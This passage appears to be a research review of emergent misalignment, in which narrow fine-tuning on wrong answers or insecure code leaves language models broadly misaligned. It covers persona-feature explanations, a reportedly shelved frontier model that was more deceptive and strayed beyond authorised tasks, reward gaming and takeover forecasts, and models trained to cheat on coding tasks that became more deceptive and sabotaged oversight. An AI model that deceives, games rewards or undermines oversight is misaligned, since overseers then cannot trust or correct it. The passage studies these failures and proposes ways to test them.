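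In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with code and with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they wrote 6,000 questions and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning undoing earlier safety training.

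The misbehaviour also appeared when researchers used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains no examples of malicious writing, so this result suggests that the model already had a general pattern of misbehaviour.

Rates of misaligned answers vary a great deal between models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers to between 16.7% and 35.0% of test prompts. Copies trained on good advice in the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240 (0.4%).

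Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models across 13 training datasets, 12 of which had control versions with the same prompts and harmless answers. They measured eight behaviours, including deception and flattery, and expressed each change as a share of the room for things to get worse:

```
shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)
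```

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size, and was near zero for the controls. Ministral lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen's unusual architecture may have limited how much the fine-tuning method could change it. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight original questions but still increased discriminatory answers, with a shift of 0.18, so a low score on one set of questions does not rule out a change elsewhere.

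### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas learned in pretraining. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens the persona because the persona makes the wrong answers more likely, and the model then also shows the persona's other behaviour.

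Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, a higher share than fine-tuning had produced. Strengthening random features almost never had this effect. The team searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but it did when a language model had first rewritten the same material as questions and answers.

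Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured the distance from each of 822 chatbot prompts to the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the layer that gave the best result in each case, though the pattern held across many layers. In the same models before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

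Rewriting advice as code while keeping its content also cut misalignment by about half. The internal direction associated with misalignment differed between datasets, and removing the direction learned from insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. These results are evidence against a single evil persona behind every case, but persona features could still cause the behaviour while similarity to the training data determines where it appears.

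In both accounts, the model's state before fine-tuning matters. Zhang and colleagues predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores from activations before fine-tuning. They also tried several learning schedules, but none clearly reduced misalignment while fitting the narrow data equally well. They cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that models learn general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to one task. This resembles the finding by Cruz and colleagues, with general misbehaviour as the easy feature and confined misbehaviour as the hard one.

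Fine-tuning on data that people approve of can still cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

The effect is easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code after longer training. Huang and colleagues' relearning experiments suggest that a model repaired this way may also become misaligned again more quickly.

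### Evidence from frontier systems in 2026

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

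In November, Paul Christiano warned of a high risk that AI will take over within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for scoring high instead of helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He raised a similar concern in 2020, that a model might learn to give whatever answer looks best to its graders.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that a leading developer can still train a model that fails its own alignment tests. Without the training details, outsiders can't tell whether the model learned a flawed reward correctly, generalised wrongly from a good one, or kept an unwanted tendency from pretraining. They also have no otherwise identical model, trained without the suspected cause, to compare it with. The case therefore provides little evidence about any particular way of adding human judgment. Testing caught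 the problem before release, but the case doesn't show how many problems such tests miss.

Christiano's warning is a forecast, and controlled experiments can test only parts of the reasoning behind it. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that they had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. That supports the concern that gaming a reward can spread to other behaviour, though it is not evidence of a takeover.

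### Telling a changed bias from a learned behaviour

The most direct test of a changed bias is to train the model on new ambiguous data. Suppose developers have used people's explanations to retrain a model to prefer correct answers to agreeable ones. They could compare it with the original model and with a control trained to imitate the retrained model's answers. They would train all three on the same examples from a new subject, in which the correct answer always agrees with the user, and then test them on questions where the user is wrong.

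If the explained model gives more correct answers than the others, its bias may have changed. But it may simply have carried its old habit into the new subject. The developers should therefore measure all three models on that subject before the ambiguous training too. They could also borrow the matching step from Huang and colleagues and reverse the learned behaviour until all three score alike. With invented numbers, the possible results might look like this:

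| Correct answers when the user is wrong | Explained model | Imitation control | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reversal, before ambiguous training | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After ambiguous training, if explanations changed the bias | 65% | 35% | 35% |
| After ambiguous training, if they taught only a behaviour | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Repeating the original training would be less informative than using ambiguous examples, because faster relearning might only mean that the model had kept traces of its old answers. A negative result after reversal would also be hard to interpret, since the reversal could have destroyed a real change in the bias. The developers would need to run the test both with and without the reversal.

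Developers could use the design by Cruz and colleagues to measure the size of the change. They would vary the share of new examples that separate the two rules and find the point at which each model learns the right one. If the original model needs 5% and the model given explanations needs 1%, the explanations have replaced four fifths of the separating examples. Developers could also measure extractability before and after the intervention, to see whether the intervention made correctness easier for the model to detect. They could then train on examples that favour the agreeable rule, to see how much contrary evidence it takes to override the new bias.

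Tests of whether an added bias lasts need to cover situations that resemble the original training as well as ones that don't. Domingues and colleagues describe a 2026 finding by Dubiński and colleagues that some remedies for emergent misalignment leave models that pass standard tests but misbehave when the context contains certain triggers. Inoculation prompting may have a similar problem, because a later prompt can bring back the trait it was meant to suppress. Activations can give an earlier warning than behavioral tests. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But a change in activations doesn't prove that the bias has changed, so developers would also need to alter the feature and check whether the model then learns differently.

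Developers could test the bias under strong optimisation by continuing to train models with and without it against the same imperfect reward, and having people who did not supply that reward judge the answers. This would show whether the model with the added bias resists over-optimisation for longer or only starts with better answers.

With three models, five shares of separating examples and five random seeds, these designs require 75 runs before any reversal or further optimisation. That is feasible for small models but probably not for the largest ones, and the existing results don't show how to extrapolate from one to the other. Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost their tuning faster at first. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and emergent misalignment, but they did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.
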